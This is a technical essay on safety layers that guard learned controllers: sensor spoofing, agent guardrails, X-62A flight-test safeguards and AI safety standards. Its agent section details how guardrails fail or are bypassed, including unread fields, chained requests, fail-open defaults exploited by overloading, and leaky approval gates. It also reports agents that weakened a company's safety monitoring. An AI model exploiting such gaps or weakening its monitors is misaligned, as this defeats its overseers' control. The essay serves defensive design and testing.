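|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6, 12 | 6 or 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 6, 12, 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 6, 12, 12 | 6 or 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 6, 6, 12, 12, 12 | 12 |

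The number is 2*q* because the layer has to rule out every rival explanation of the readings. Up to *q* sensors can be false under each explanation, so two explanations can exclude up to 2*q* sensors. If another sensor remains, both explanations must match its reading and therefore give the same pressure. The vessel therefore needs at least 2*q* + 1 such sensors. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) gives the matching limit that nobody can reliably reconstruct a system's state once half or more of its sensors are under attack. On the A320, ice had disabled two of the three sensors, which is more than half.

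The measurements can be of different kinds. In a closed vessel of boiling water, a thermometer can substitute for a pressure sensor because the temperature determines the steam pressure, but a meter that measures only the flow of water into the vessel cannot.

The layer also only needs to determine the quantities that its safety limit depends on. Al-Eryani simulated a mobile network in which a learned controller managed the load on six cells arranged in a ring. Six measurements came from phones, which an attacker might control, and two came from trustworthy counters inside base stations. The layer could tolerate one false measurement if the limit applied to every cell, two if it applied to a single cell, and three if it applied only to the total load.

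Adding trustworthy counters made a larger difference. The next results are for a limit that applies to every cell:

| Trustworthy counters | Tolerable false measurements if any might be false | Tolerable false measurements if only the phones' might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the layer can tolerate six tampered measurements instead of two if it takes account of which measurements are trustworthy. Those six are all the phone measurements. Three counters are enough to determine the load on every cell without the phones, but two are not. On the heated vessel, one tamper-proof pressure sensor would be enough, although it could still fail by chance and would need a monitor and proof tests.

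The best positions for the counters aren't obvious. In one comparison, two counters in neighbouring cells let the layer tolerate two false measurements, while two on opposite sides of the ring let it tolerate only one. Al-Eryani warns that another network could reverse this result. The proof assumes a linear model and a fixed set of corrupted measurements, and most of the figures come from this one small network.

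Ordinary measurement error requires an extra margin. If an uncompromised pressure sensor is accurate to within 0.2 bar, two explanations consistent with its reading can imply pressures up to 0.4 bar apart. The vessel should therefore normally run at least 0.4 bar below the trip limit to avoid unnecessary stops.

Errors in the model can also make a design look more robust than it is. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to simulated data, an error of about 0.14% raised the calculated number of false measurements the design could tolerate from one to three. The fitted model made some quantities look determinable when any real measurement error would have hidden them. Designers should therefore count a quantity as determinable only if it exceeds a stated minimum margin.

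### Too few trustworthy measurements

A layer that doesn't meet the condition can stay safe by assuming the worst plausible case. If two sensors read 6 and 12 bar and either could be false, the trip should act on the 12 bar reading. But anyone who can raise one reading can stop the plant. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a layer that relied on one plausible estimate let the load reach 53 times its limit. A layer that used the worst plausible estimate kept the load below 60% of the limit, but the attacker could force it to hand control to the backup controller.

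This works for the heated vessel, which has a safe state, but a vehicle may have no action that is safe in every plausible situation. If one set of readings puts a lorry just ahead and another puts it just behind, both braking and not braking could be dangerous. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) shows that a finite number of plausible states can remain when there is some redundancy but less than the 2*q* condition requires. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) describes a safety filter that searches for a command that is safe in all of them. Such a command always exists if the 2*q* condition holds. With less redundancy, it is generally hard to tell in advance whether one will exist.

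### Authentic but misleading readings

A digital signature can show that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody changed it on the way, but according to *Physical AI*, it does not show that the reading is recent or correct. An old reading still has a valid signature, so the layer also needs a trustworthy timestamp. A compromised sensor can sign a false reading, and a sensor behind a plugged pipe can sign a reading of the pressure trapped in the pipe.

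A correct reading may still be unrepresentative, and authentication can't detect this. A thermometer beside the heated vessel's cold inlet may accurately measure the liquid there while the rest is much hotter. In the mobile network, a phone can accurately report a poor connection that its owner deliberately caused.

If phones create real extra load, the measurements are right and the layer can respond as it would to any other demand. In another simulation, Al-Eryani found that the layer kept the network safe with two extra sessions per period in one cell, but not with five. With five, the layer still detected the overload and switched to the backup controller, which wasn't powerful enough to correct it. If someone can change conditions around a sensor without changing the quantity that the layer needs to know, designers should count that sensor among the *q* that may be false, even if it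 signs every reading.

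## Rule-based safeguards around software agents

A *software agent* is a system in which a language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. A shop can use one to answer customers, look up orders, pay refunds and send emails. To pay a refund, the model writes a request to use a *tool*, here the refund function, and a program called a framework reads the request and runs the tool. A protective layer, usually called a safeguard or guardrail, can check each request before the tool runs. The model is the learned controller, and the shop's money and records correspond to the heated vessel.

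### From a request to a decision

A software agent's request consists of named fields, such as the tool, the amount and the user, so a fixed rule doesn't have to interpret free text. The Amazon Web Services guide *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that allows a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. The guide's stated requirement was "$500 or less", so the rule wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but a test that only checks whether the software follows the rule would miss it.

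The safeguard has the same three parts as the vessel's trip:

| Part | Heated vessel | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pressure sensor | Code that copies the user and amount from the request |
| Rule | Fixed pressure limit | Comparison with "John" and $500 |
| Actuator | Contactor | Code that runs the tool or withholds the request |

In Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, a check can allow a request, refuse it, defer it, refer it to a person or change its contents. If several checks disagree, a refusal takes priority.

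In Microsoft's example for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent's request has the customer's address in the "to" field, but an unknown address in the "bcc" field, which would secretly receive a copy. The safeguard returns an instruction to block the request and a reason. The request also includes the model's explanation of why it chose the tool. A cautious rule would ignore that explanation, because the model is what the safeguard is meant to guard against. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into rules, takes its facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule just by asserting that a customer qualifies.

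Rules that check each request separately can miss dangers that arise from several requests together. For example, two $400 refunds on the same order would both pass a $500 limit on each refund. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) describes a simulated military agent that obtains protected medical status for a flight, plans a route across the front line and then adds ammunition to the cargo list. Each step is acceptable alone, but the combination is not. The ammunition appears only in the list's free text, so a rule that checks only the cargo field would also miss it. The paper's safeguard keeps a record of earlier actions and combines rules about place, timing and the meaning of text. It stopped every simulated attack, while a substantial share succeeded when any one or two kinds of rule were used without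 the others.

The actuator can also fail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, five of which can hold an action until a person approves it. In all five, other actions in the same step could go ahead while the person was still deciding. Some frameworks also let actions finish after reporting the run as cancelled or timed out. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every outside action must pass through. The gate adds about a millisecond to each change the agent makes, and it works only if the agent has no other route to its tools.

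### Eighteen safeguards that ran without protecting

In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) looked for safeguards that kept running even though the evidence they needed never led to a decision. Liao searched public records of software repairs, then gave the same test input to the versions before and after each repair. Liao counted a case only if the old version ran normally but missed the input and the repaired version caught it.

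This confirmed 18 cases in 11 project groups. In 14 of them, the failure reached a point where the safeguard should have blocked or changed something:

- Five let through content that the safeguard should have blocked, filtered or rewritten.
- Three carried on past a point where the agent should have stopped or handed over to a person.
- Six failed to run or update a rule, limit or check that someone had configured.

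The other four affected the evidence given to an evaluator or a log.

One case involved NeMo Guardrails, a safeguard library from NVIDIA. Its pattern detector searches text for patterns such as card numbers. In Liao's test, the detector correctly reported a match, but no code turned that report into a decision to block, so the text went through. The equivalent fault on the heated vessel would be a trip whose sensor and logic unit work but whose output wire isn't connected to the contactor. An integrity monitor that checked only whether the detector was running, or even whether it found the match, would have raised no alarm. The repair added the missing code, and NVIDIA's current documentation lists a function that returns "blocked" when the detector finds a match.

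Liao sorts the cases by the first broken link between evidence and decision:

| Broken link | What goes wrong | Similar fault on the heated vessel | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence moves to a field or object that the safeguard doesn't read | The liquid now goes into a second vessel, but the sensor is still on the first | 5 |
| Adapter | The safeguard detects the problem, but the result doesn't reach the action | The logic unit's output wire is loose | 5 |
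| Authority | Two sources describe the same event, and the safeguard reads the wrong one | The trip reads the controller's estimate instead of its own sensor | 4 |
| Surface | A new kind of input bypasses the check or appears after it | A new section of the vessel has no sensor | 4 |

In one carrier failure, a safeguard detected a forbidden tool request nested inside a message but discarded the violation because the label marking the request as still pending was attached only to the outer message. In an authority failure, a harmless text field can hide what the structured request will do. Surface failures occur when a safeguard built for text messages doesn't receive images or live streams. Anthropic warns of a similar gap in Claude Code, where a check registered only for the Bash command line never runs on Windows machines that use PowerShell.

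The sample does not measure how common these failures are. Liao chose cases that were feasible to reproduce, and a search for repairs misses faults that nobody has noticed. A random batch of 55 software changes contained no confirmed case, but that batch is too small to rule out a rate of a few percent. The study also doesn't show that any of the 18 safeguards ever worked. Eight of the cases involved a new kind of input that an existing policy should have covered, and others may have been broken from the start.

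### Marker tests

Liao's test, which the paper calls a "canary contract", works as follows:

1. Choose a harmless marker that the rule must catch, such as an invented password or the name of a forbidden tool.
2. Place it on one path only, for example in a field that an update has just added.
3. Check that the safeguard saw the marker.
4. Check that the right decision followed.

The marker must be on only one path because otherwise a working path would hide a broken one, just as a working trip can hide a broken duplicate. Steps 3 and 4 find different faults. The NeMo detector would have passed step 3 and failed step 4. Ordinary software tests passed in all five cases that Liao examined more closely, and checking visibility alone was not enough in two of them.

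A marker test is a proof test for software, since the tester simulates a demand and follows it through to the final action. The tester should check the tool's actual effect, as with the heater's current on the vessel, for example by confirming that a marked email never reached a test mailbox. Khan's results show why a log entry isn't enough to confirm that a run has stopped. The tester should also check that a harmless request without the marker goes through, because a safeguard that blocked everything would pass the other checks.

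Some products include a marker, which is a test input with a known correct response. *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System*, a guide from the security company Palo Alto Networks to its safeguard for Copilot Studio, supplies a prompt that must always produce a visible block. This tests much more than the connection check during setup, which shows only that the service is reachable and working. The prompt can expose broken links, but because the answer is fixed in advance, it reveals little about whether the safeguard would recognise a real attack. It also tests only the path that prompts take, so a tool's input fields need markers of their own.

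Operators should run these tests after every change to the framework, the model, the tools or the rules, because a faulty update can disable the safeguard on every agent that receives it. The setting that blocks requests when the safeguard fails may also work only in some software versions. According to the AI-monitoring company Fiddler, versions of the LiteLLM gateway before 1.91.0 accept this setting but ignore it without warning.

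Scheduled tests are still necessary because passwords expire and people change settings between updates. AWS offers a log-only mode, which is useful for trying out new rules, in which the safeguard records what it would have blocked but doesn't block it. If someone forgets to switch this mode off, it leaves the system unprotected, like a forgotten bypass on a safety trip, but the log keeps filling with plausible decisions.

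*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent with 827 automatic checks. For months, 67 checks had run on empty text and tested nothing. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automatic indicators looked normal. People reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. Wu now deliberately breaks the system to confirm that each check responds. This is one operator's account of one system, but it supports testing the checks as well as the agent.

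The test interval has to be short because agents can place frequent demands on a safeguard. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests a day and the safeguard should block one in a thousand. With daily tests, a fault that appears at a random time lasts 12 hours on average and lets through about five dangerous requests. Hourly tests reduce this to about 0.2. Marker tests use few resources and don't take the safeguard out of service, so hourly testing is realistic here, though not for a pressure trip.

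### When the safeguard doesn't answer

A safeguard often runs as a separate service, which may be slow, unreachable or broken. Software engineers say that a system "fails open" if the action then goes ahead and "fails closed" if it doesn't. (The words work the other way round for the vessel's contactor, which has to open to make the vessel safe.)

Many products fail open by default. In Claude Code, an action normally proceeds if the script that checks it is missing or crashes. A script that exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for an error, normally doesn't block the action either, because the blocking code is 2. Anthropic provides a setting that blocks the action when a check fails, and suggests testing it by leaving the script missing, asking for a harmless command such as listing files, and confirming that Claude Code blocks it.

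Copilot Studio runs the tool if the safeguard takes longer than a second to answer. Microsoft's guide gives administrators the option to block the tool instead, but it also states without qualification that the tool runs after a second without an answer. An administrator who chooses blocking should therefore disconnect the safeguard and check whether the tool still runs.

The default response to a safeguard's failure can differ even within one product. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a safeguard on the LiteLLM gateway, which passes requests between applications and language models. This safeguard blocks requests when its service is unreachable. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes another on the same gateway that lets them through and logs the failure. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes a safeguard with separate settings for an unreachable service and an unusable answer, both of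 which let actions through by default. A marker test with the service disconnected checks only the first setting, so testers also need to send back a deliberately garbled answer to check the second.

A working safeguard can also receive a request that no rule mentions. The rule system that AWS describes refuses such requests, so a new tool stays blocked until someone writes a rule that permits it. This prevents some surface failures, but a rule that permits emails to customers might still allow them after an update adds a "bcc" field that the rule doesn't examine.

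Blocking by default turns every outage of the safeguard into an outage of the agent. The earlier comparison between an alarm and a forced stop applies here too. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *H* the harm from one of them, and *s* the cost of delaying a harmless request. During an outage, blocking is cheaper when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*s*

If one request in a thousand is dangerous and a delay costs $1, blocking saves money on average when a dangerous request would cause more than $999 in harm. By this measure, the shop should allow refunds under $500 but block emails that could expose its customer records. It can set the default separately for each tool, and keep a few simple rules on the agent's own computer so that harmless lookups continue during an outage.

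The calculation assumes that outages are independent of dangerous requests. An attacker who can overload the safeguard will send the dangerous request while the safeguard is down. During an outage, *p* could then be far above one in a thousand, and blocking would be better even for small refunds. Blocking is therefore the safer default for tools that outsiders can influence.

However, refusing a request isn't always safe. If the safeguard fails after an agent has withdrawn money from one account but before it has deposited the money in another, blocking the deposit leaves the transfer incomplete. Khan's gate doesn't undo the first step. Designers can avoid the problem by combining both steps into a single tool or by checking the whole operation before it starts.

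When the safeguard is working, a refusal may do less harm than it seems. In *NOMOS*, the refusal names the rule, so the agent can try another plan. The safeguards in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can also suggest a correction, and they alert a person if the agent runs out of attempts. Kekatos and colleagues found that four in five simulated episodes with a refusal still reached an acceptable outcome. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which fixed checks raised the share of tasks completed by stopping the agent from making changes that would have ruined the task. None of this helps during an outage, because a safeguard that blocks by default then refuses every plan the agent tries.

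The agent should not be able to edit the rules or the failure setting, because anyone who can edit either one can switch off the protection. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding tasks. Claude Code lets an organisation's administrators install checks that ordinary user and project settings can't disable. The marker tests should also run from an account that the agent can't change.

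## Fielded systems and standards

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to test experimental flight controls. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let learned controllers fly it while keeping a fixed protective layer from the 1990s in place.

### Safety trips on the X-62A

The layer consists of "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the site that the team did not change the trips when it added the learned controllers. Gray said every test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

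The controllers, by contrast, changed constantly. Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is located, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. No team could have repeated a full safety argument for the controller at that pace. A team member told the defence magazine ADBR that the first flights showed some differences from the simulations but no major problems.

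The programme ended in mock dogfights with a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Trips of this kind would not have detected how close the aircraft were. Hobbs and colleagues' hazard analysis of a proposed X-62A flight test lists the quantities that such trips may monitor, including airspeed, angle of attack, roll rate and the positions of the control surfaces. These all describe the aircraft's own motion, so the safety pilot or a separate layer has to keep it clear of the other aircraft.

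Flights have continued with new tasks. DefenseScoop reports 27 autonomous intercepts of an airborne target over eight flights, and The Aviationist (2026) describes tests of missile-evasion software, again with pilots on board who can disengage it. There seem to be no published figures on how often the trips have acted, how often they did so needlessly, or how often technicians test them.

### What happens when the layer fails

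The hazard analysis gives a better idea of how engineers would monitor such a layer. In the proposed formation flight described earlier, the filter around the neural network prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside its airspace, with the trips and the safety pilot as backups.

If the filter can't produce a safe command, it must send an error signal to a selector, the switch that decides which commands reach the aircraft. The selector then automatically gives control to the pilot. The pilot also sees whether the filter is on, intervening, faulty or short of data, and whether the device that runs the trips is working. The selector reports when it receives no signal, which would reveal a filter that had failed without sending an error.

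These signals cover failures that the filter detects in itself and cases where it stops sending signals. They would not reveal a filter that calculated a wrong command and passed it on without detecting the error. The design relies on the trips and the pilot's judgement for that case.

In the analysis's diagram, the pilot's takeover command passes through the same device that runs the automatic trips. If that device failed, the aircraft could lose both the trips and the pilot's override, unless it had a separate disconnect.

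Before each test, the system must confirm that the aircraft starts far enough from the airspace boundary and from the other aircraft for the filter to protect it. Hobbs and colleagues leave designers to set the acceptable rates of missed interventions and false alarms.

### A safety filter in flight

A different filter has flown on the X-62A, with a human pilot in place of the neural network. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. They believe these flights were the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

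The filter blends two commands instead of solving an optimisation problem:

*u*<sub>act</sub> = (1 − *w*)*u*<sub>des</sub> + *w* *u*<sub>backup</sub>

Here *u*<sub>des</sub> is the pilot's command and *u*<sub>backup</sub> is the command for a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. At each step, the filter predicts how that turn would go from the present state and finds the smallest margin *h* to any limit along the way. The margin sets the weight *w*:

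*w* = e<sup>−*k* max(0, *h*)</sup>

With no margin left, *w* is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup has 37% of the control at a margin of 1/*k* and 5% at 3/*k*. If the pilot requests 4 g and the backup's command is 1 g, the filter commands about 2.9 g at a margin of 1/*k*.

The pilot tried to break each limit on purpose:

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
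| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Stayed inside, with mild bouncing near the limit |
| Airspace boundary | Kept trying to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Stayed inside |
| Boundary, floor and load together | Made several attempts in ten minutes | Boundary and floor held, load slightly exceeded |

The load overshoots occurred because the filter limited only the command to 4 g, on the simplifying assumption that the real aircraft would approach the commanded value smoothly. Singletary and colleagues suggest a wider margin or a more detailed model. The bouncing came from the blending, because the weight rose and fell as the pilot pushed against the limit. Giving the backup more control would reduce the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

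Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but a filter that failed one test in five would still pass 14 in a row about 4% of the time, so the flights provide little evidence about rare failures. Some tests also involved rapid losses of speed, a hazard the filter does not yet cover. The researchers propose adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to address it.

For learned controllers, the evidence comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related safety layer around a neural network trained by trial and error, in a detailed model of the X-62A built with flight-test data. A model fitted to past flights can still miss the kind of overshoot that appeared in flight.

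### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Auto GCAS, the system that takes over an F-16 about to hit the ground, is a useful comparison because it has been in service since late 2014. The controller it guards is the pilot. According to Singletary and colleagues, ground collisions are the leading cause of F-16 deaths.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

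The cockpit warnings "altitude" and then "pull up" had already sounded, but the pilot was unconscious and couldn't respond. A protective layer that only raises an alarm can't help when the failure also incapacitates the person meant to respond.

The layer may only roll the aircraft upright and pull up. Its requirements forbid a recovery that would harm the pilot or the aircraft, or any recovery when a subsystem the layer relies on has failed. The self-checks therefore have to run before any emergency, because a dive like the student's leaves no time to discover bad navigation data.

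A rescue shows that the system can work, but not how often it does. To estimate hazard coverage, analysts also need to count the crashes that a working system failed to prevent. If there were ten rescues and no such crashes, analysts could say with 95% confidence only that coverage is at least about 74%. A crash that occurred after a hidden failure had switched the system off would count against its reliability, not its coverage.

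A fleet's learned controllers can also change faster than its pilots. Air forces train pilots one at a time, so the mix of dangers that Auto GCAS faces shifts slowly, whereas a software update can change the controller in every aircraft on the same day.

### The state of the standards

Several bodies are writing rules for AI in safety systems, and most of the work was unfinished in December 2026.

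The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the standards listing for IEC (2026), which still showed that part as in development. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements; its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, includes in its scope conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI. The heated vessel has this arrangement after the plant installs its neural network. The project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*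 shows that voting on a draft of the part of TS 22440 with worked examples closed in April 2026.

ISO published a specification for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in late 2024. It works alongside ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that perform inadequately even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't see through fog. In October 2026, ISO registered a project for the first part of a full ISO 8800 series. That part will define the series' vocabulary.

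In aviation, Slagel and colleagues cite runtime assurance guidelines from NASA and the American standards body ASTM (F3269). The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from January 2027. The EU has since changed its general AI rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which *ARC-2* (2026) cites as published in July, so machine builders will have to read the two together.

### Learned components inside the layer

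These documents generally allow learned components in a protective layer, but they make them harder to justify.

The IEC draft of February 2025 relies on three classes of AI software from TR 5469. Engineers can develop class I software under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows which methods would be enough for class III. The draft applies to class I directly and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. It makes no such provision for class III software, although its integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. A plant that wanted a neural network in its pressure trip would therefore have to show that the network was class I or II. The second edition is more restrictive. It mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards.

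The Machinery Regulation allows safety components that learn, but an outside body must assess them before sale. ISO/PAS 8800 applies wherever AI contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). That can include a learned part of the protective layer as well as a learned controller. ASTM F3269 relies on trusted components to bound an untrusted one, so a learned component in the protective layer would first have to be shown to be trustworthy.

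Keeping AI out of the protective layer avoids most of this work. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) proposes a system that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to a plant's operators. An independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic provides the protection. The draft TS 22440 grades uses of AI from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to D, where it has no effect on the safety function. The paper places its predictor at level D, which lets the designers use existing risk-reduction methods.

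The case for level D is weaker for a learned controller than for a learned adviser. The hydrogen system only informs people, whereas the vessel's network sets the heater. Retraining that network can change how often the trip must act and which hazards it must respond to, even if the network isn't connected to the trip's wiring. An adviser can also make the shutdown system act more often if operators trust a wrong prediction and wait.

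### Detecting the layer's own failures

The functional-safety standards are strictest about hardware failures. The third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common-cause failures and on diagnostic functions, the standard's term for automatic checks, according to the listing for Part 2 (IEC, 2026). Under both this edition and the previous one, engineers must show that the layer meets its target failure rate. They can combine a monitor, proof tests and redundancy to do so, and they need not detect every failure immediately.

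For cars, the applicable standard depends on which part has failed. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and every element that is not an AI model. A hand-written braking layer beside a learned driving system must therefore meet the latent-fault limits described earlier. If the layer contains a neural network, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network, while ISO 26262 still covers the chip that runs it.

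A network can fail without a fault in the chip, which makes diagnostic coverage hard to apply. Engineers can list the ways a contactor fails, but not all the images in which a network will miss a pedestrian. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade-press article, makes a similar point and describes a substitute for diagnostic coverage, in which carmakers must define the conditions in which the AI can operate safely and show that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving. This is closer to the monitoring of assumptions discussed earlier than to a check on a relay.

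The Machinery Regulation requires that a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system not lead to a hazardous situation. It leaves the method of meeting this requirement to the manufacturer and to supporting standards. For a protective layer that seldom acts, a manufacturer could hardly show compliance without some way of finding hidden failures.

Tampering gets less attention. The IEC draft requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but refers them to separate security standards for protection against them.

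### Retesting when the model changes

In their introduction to runtime assurance, Hobbs and colleagues list as an advantage that engineers can change the controller without repeating the verification. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* takes the stricter view that evidence for one configuration can't be presumed valid after a material change.

The two positions concern different evidence. A proof that the layer keeps the machine within its limits can hold for every controller that satisfies the proof's assumptions, but a measurement of hazard coverage can't, as the simulated car showed at five stages of training. The X-62A's trips are closer to the first case because they guard the aircraft's own flight limits, which stay the same whichever software is flying. The team could therefore reasonably leave the trips unchanged while the software changed over 21 flights.

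But engineers also need to check a proof's assumptions against each new controller. Suppose a drone's layer checks the distance to the drone ahead every half second and can brake at 4 m/s². If the gap never closes faster than 10 m/s, the layer needs 17.5 m to prevent a collision, 5 m for the delay and 12.5 m for braking. If the drone closes at up to 15 m/s after retraining, the layer needs about 36 m. The original proof is still valid, but only for closing speeds up to 10 m/s. Engineers must either check the top closing speed after each update or have something other than the controller enforce the 10 m/s limit.

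The standards cover changes to the protective layer more clearly than changes to the controller. The IEC draft has a clause on modification and retrofit that is clearly relevant when a plant alters its trip. Retraining a controller that is outside the safety system is a less obvious case, which the standards address mainly through the hazard analysis, because a controller that places more demands on the trip undermines the figures on which the trip's integrity level is based.

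ISO/PAS 8800 treats development as a cycle in which engineers derive an AI system's safety requirements from several inputs, including shortcomings that appear in operation. A weakness in a retrained model can therefore lead to new requirements and new tests of the model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* does not list the share of dangers that a separate layer averts among these inputs, so a carmaker would have to add that measurement.

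Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine may not change its own safety settings, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A software update that the manufacturer did not plan can count as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk, and therefore requires new protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new safety assessment. A planned update doesn't fall under this definition, so a manufacturer that retrains its controllers every month relies heavily on its original assessment having anticipated those updates.

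The proposed X-62A test goes further on this point than any of these rules. It would try the filter with a scripted controller and with neural networks, first in simulation and then in flight. One network would have trained with the filter running and another without it. Flying both with the same filter would show how much the filter's performance depends on the controller's training.
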